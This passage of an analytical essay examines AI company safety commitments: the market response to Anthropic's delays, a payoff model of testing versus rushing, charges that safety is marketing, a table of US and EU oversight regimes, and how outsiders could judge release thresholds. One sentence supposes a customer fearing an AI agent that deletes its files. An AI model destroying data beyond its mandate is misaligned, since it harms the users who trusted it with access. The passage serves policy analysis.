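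Even if the essay moved the price, we wouldn't know which part of it investors liked. Some may have liked its proposed law, which could burden companies trying to catch up with Anthropic. Some may have taken the delay as a hint that the next model was very powerful. Anyone who had read the October prospectus already knew about a training delay.

A proper test would average the response to many announcements, after subtracting the movement of similar shares. Suppose the remaining daily movement has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and a safety delay really adds 2. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about

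7.84 × (8/2)² ≈ 125

announcements. With a calmer share, whose unexplained movement was 2 points, about 8 would do. One Monday in November is not enough in either case.

### The race to the top

Amodei's case for markets relies more on recruits and customers than on shareholders. In what he calls the "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition pushes others to copy it. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

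Embedded evaluators are a good recent example. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that when Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September, Altman promised that OpenAI would "do the same". Mowshowitz finds the recruiting story plausible but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His more serious objection is that a company that leads by example has to stay near the front, so it also pulls its rivals into a race for more powerful AI, and he thinks the "top" it is pulling them towards is still far from safe enough.

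Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield make the opposing argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written at OpenAI. They accept that customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products. But customers may not be able to judge an AI system's safety, other people may be the ones harmed, and the law may lag behind. Companies competing to be first may then spend less on safety than society needs, and less than they would choose to if they could count on their rivals to do the same.

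A small game with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Two companies each decide whether to test fully or rush. The table gives one company's profit in billions of dollars, and the other company faces the same choice.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests fully | 10 | 4 |
| Company rushes | 13 | 8 |

Rushing pays better whatever the rival does, so both companies rush and earn 8 billion, although both would earn 10 billion if they tested. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield describe this problem. Suppose that customers and recruits reward a company that tests fully with an extra *r* billion. If *r* is more than 4, testing always pays better, and Amodei's race works by itself. If *r* is less than 3, rushing always pays better.

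Between 3 and 4, the answer depends on trust. Let *r* be 3.5 and let *p* be the chance that the rival tests. Testing pays if

13.5*p* + 7.5(1 − *p*) > 13*p* + 8(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above one half. Here it would help a lot if each company could see that the other was really testing, and embedded evaluators could provide that. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield likewise count trust among the conditions for cooperation, along with a low cost to a company that cooperates when its rival doesn't. Companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, however. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's warning that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

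Nobody has measured *r*, and it surely differs between harms. A bank that fears an agent will delete its files may pay more for a careful one. But the women whose photos Grok edited to undress them were not choosing between chatbots, so they could not reward a safer one. The race to the top should therefore work best for safety that buyers can see and benefit from.

Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that safe AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it", according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. But it also called the returns on safety spending unclear and said that revenue depends on a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for research went to safety. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes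 from the version made public in October that the company will host evaluators but will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. A company that believed *r* was above 4 would have no reason to wait for the rest of the industry.

### Safety as marketing

Some critics call Anthropic's warnings scare-mongering meant as marketing. Stratechery sympathises with them, and asks why a company would release a version of a model it considers so dangerous. It concludes that Anthropic sincerely believes in its mission, and that each policy the mission produces also happens to be good for business.

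Tech Trenches is harsher and bases its argument on timing. Anthropic's co-founder published a warning about self-improving AI three days after the company filed confidentially for its listing, Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and the November essay came out eleven days after the listing. Tech Trenches admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. Chance could also produce a similar pattern. If a company has one launch or financing event a month, about 21 days in every 30 fall within ten days of one, so most warnings would land near an event.

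The post has better evidence in a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting to Congress and that leaked in October. What a company asks for in private is a fair test of its public position, and this bill differed from Anthropic's. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Two days after the full text surfaced, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the provision on state rules, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

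*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* criticizes from the opposite direction, arguing that founding a "safety-first" company that competed on capabilities did more harm by speeding up the race than its safety work could undo. It says openly that it is not a balanced analysis.

If Anthropic holds back a model because caution attracts customers, the public gets the same protection as if the company had acted from conscience. But the wish to attract customers gives a company no reason to take precautions that nobody can see, or to keep taking precautions once a rival's product is selling better.

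### Who can stop a release

Outsiders could make up for that if they had the power to stop a release. The table compares the main arrangements in the United States and Europe at the start of December 2026.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who tests | Before release? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government testing through CAISI | The company agrees | Government staff | Usually | None |
| White House accord | The company signed it | The company, with an outside auditor | No binding check | None |
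| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations | The developer, often with outside evaluators | Duties start before release, but no approval | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | The developer | Report due by release, but no approval | Up to $1 million per violation |
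| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | The developer | Report due by release, but no approval | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

The two voluntary arrangements rely on companies' goodwill. CAISI had one week to test Claude Opus 4.6, according to miclchen, and Anthropic could legally have launched the model whatever CAISI found. Johnson reports that Amodei wants a new law that would let the centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is justified. Six technology companies signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

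California's law carries small fines, but it makes voluntary safety promises enforceable by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a change like Anthropic's in February would be legal. New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which banned deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban came close to requiring evidence of safety before release, but the state removed it when it brought its law into line with California's.

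The European Commission has the most power of any body in the table. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw one, though it would normally do so after release. The Act has a stricter rule for high-risk uses such as hiring. The maker must show that a product meets the requirements before selling it, though in most cases the maker does this assessment itself. Those duties were postponed and will not apply until December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

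The US government took Fable 5 offline in June through export controls, not through any of these arrangements, so officials can stop a frontier model when they are alarmed enough. They acted without a published standard for what a developer must show, which makes it hard for companies to prepare and for anyone else to know whether the next model will be treated the same way. Amodei's November proposal would give an agency thresholds and the power to block a model, but *Anthropic-Aktie* notes that the proposal has no bill or sponsor in Congress.

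### Signs that a requirement holds

Until a regulator has that power, outsiders can judge a company's requirement only by its record. The company should start by publishing its threshold, with a date, before the tests begin. A log of later changes would show how close to a launch they came. Anthropic's May 2025 policy took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4. A company should explain a change made that close to a launch, even when the change is reasonable.

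Outside testers should publish their own findings, which are most useful when the testers disagree with the company. Their reports should include how long they had, which version they tested and whether customers got that version.

The company should also report how many releases it considered and how many of those it changed, delayed or stopped for safety reasons. Suppose, with invented rates, that a strict company stops one planned release in five and a lax one stops one in 50. The table shows how likely each record of stopped releases would be for each company after ten planned releases.

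| Releases stopped out of ten | Strict company | Lax company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 82% |
| One | 27% | 17% |
| Two | 30% | 1.5% |

One stopped release in ten is only 1.6 times as likely from the strict company as from the other, so we learn rather little about OpenAI from the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Two in ten would be about 20 times as likely. These figures are for two companies whose models are equally dangerous. A company that builds safer models will have fewer to stop, so the count is hard to interpret without the test results.

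A company could also raise its count of withheld models by shelving ones it had little wish to sell. The log should therefore include the planned launch date, the orders or sign-ups already received, and whether a rival was about to release something similar. The most informative entry would be a model that the company held back while customers were waiting and a competitor launched, because it failed the safety requirement on harm to people other than its buyers.
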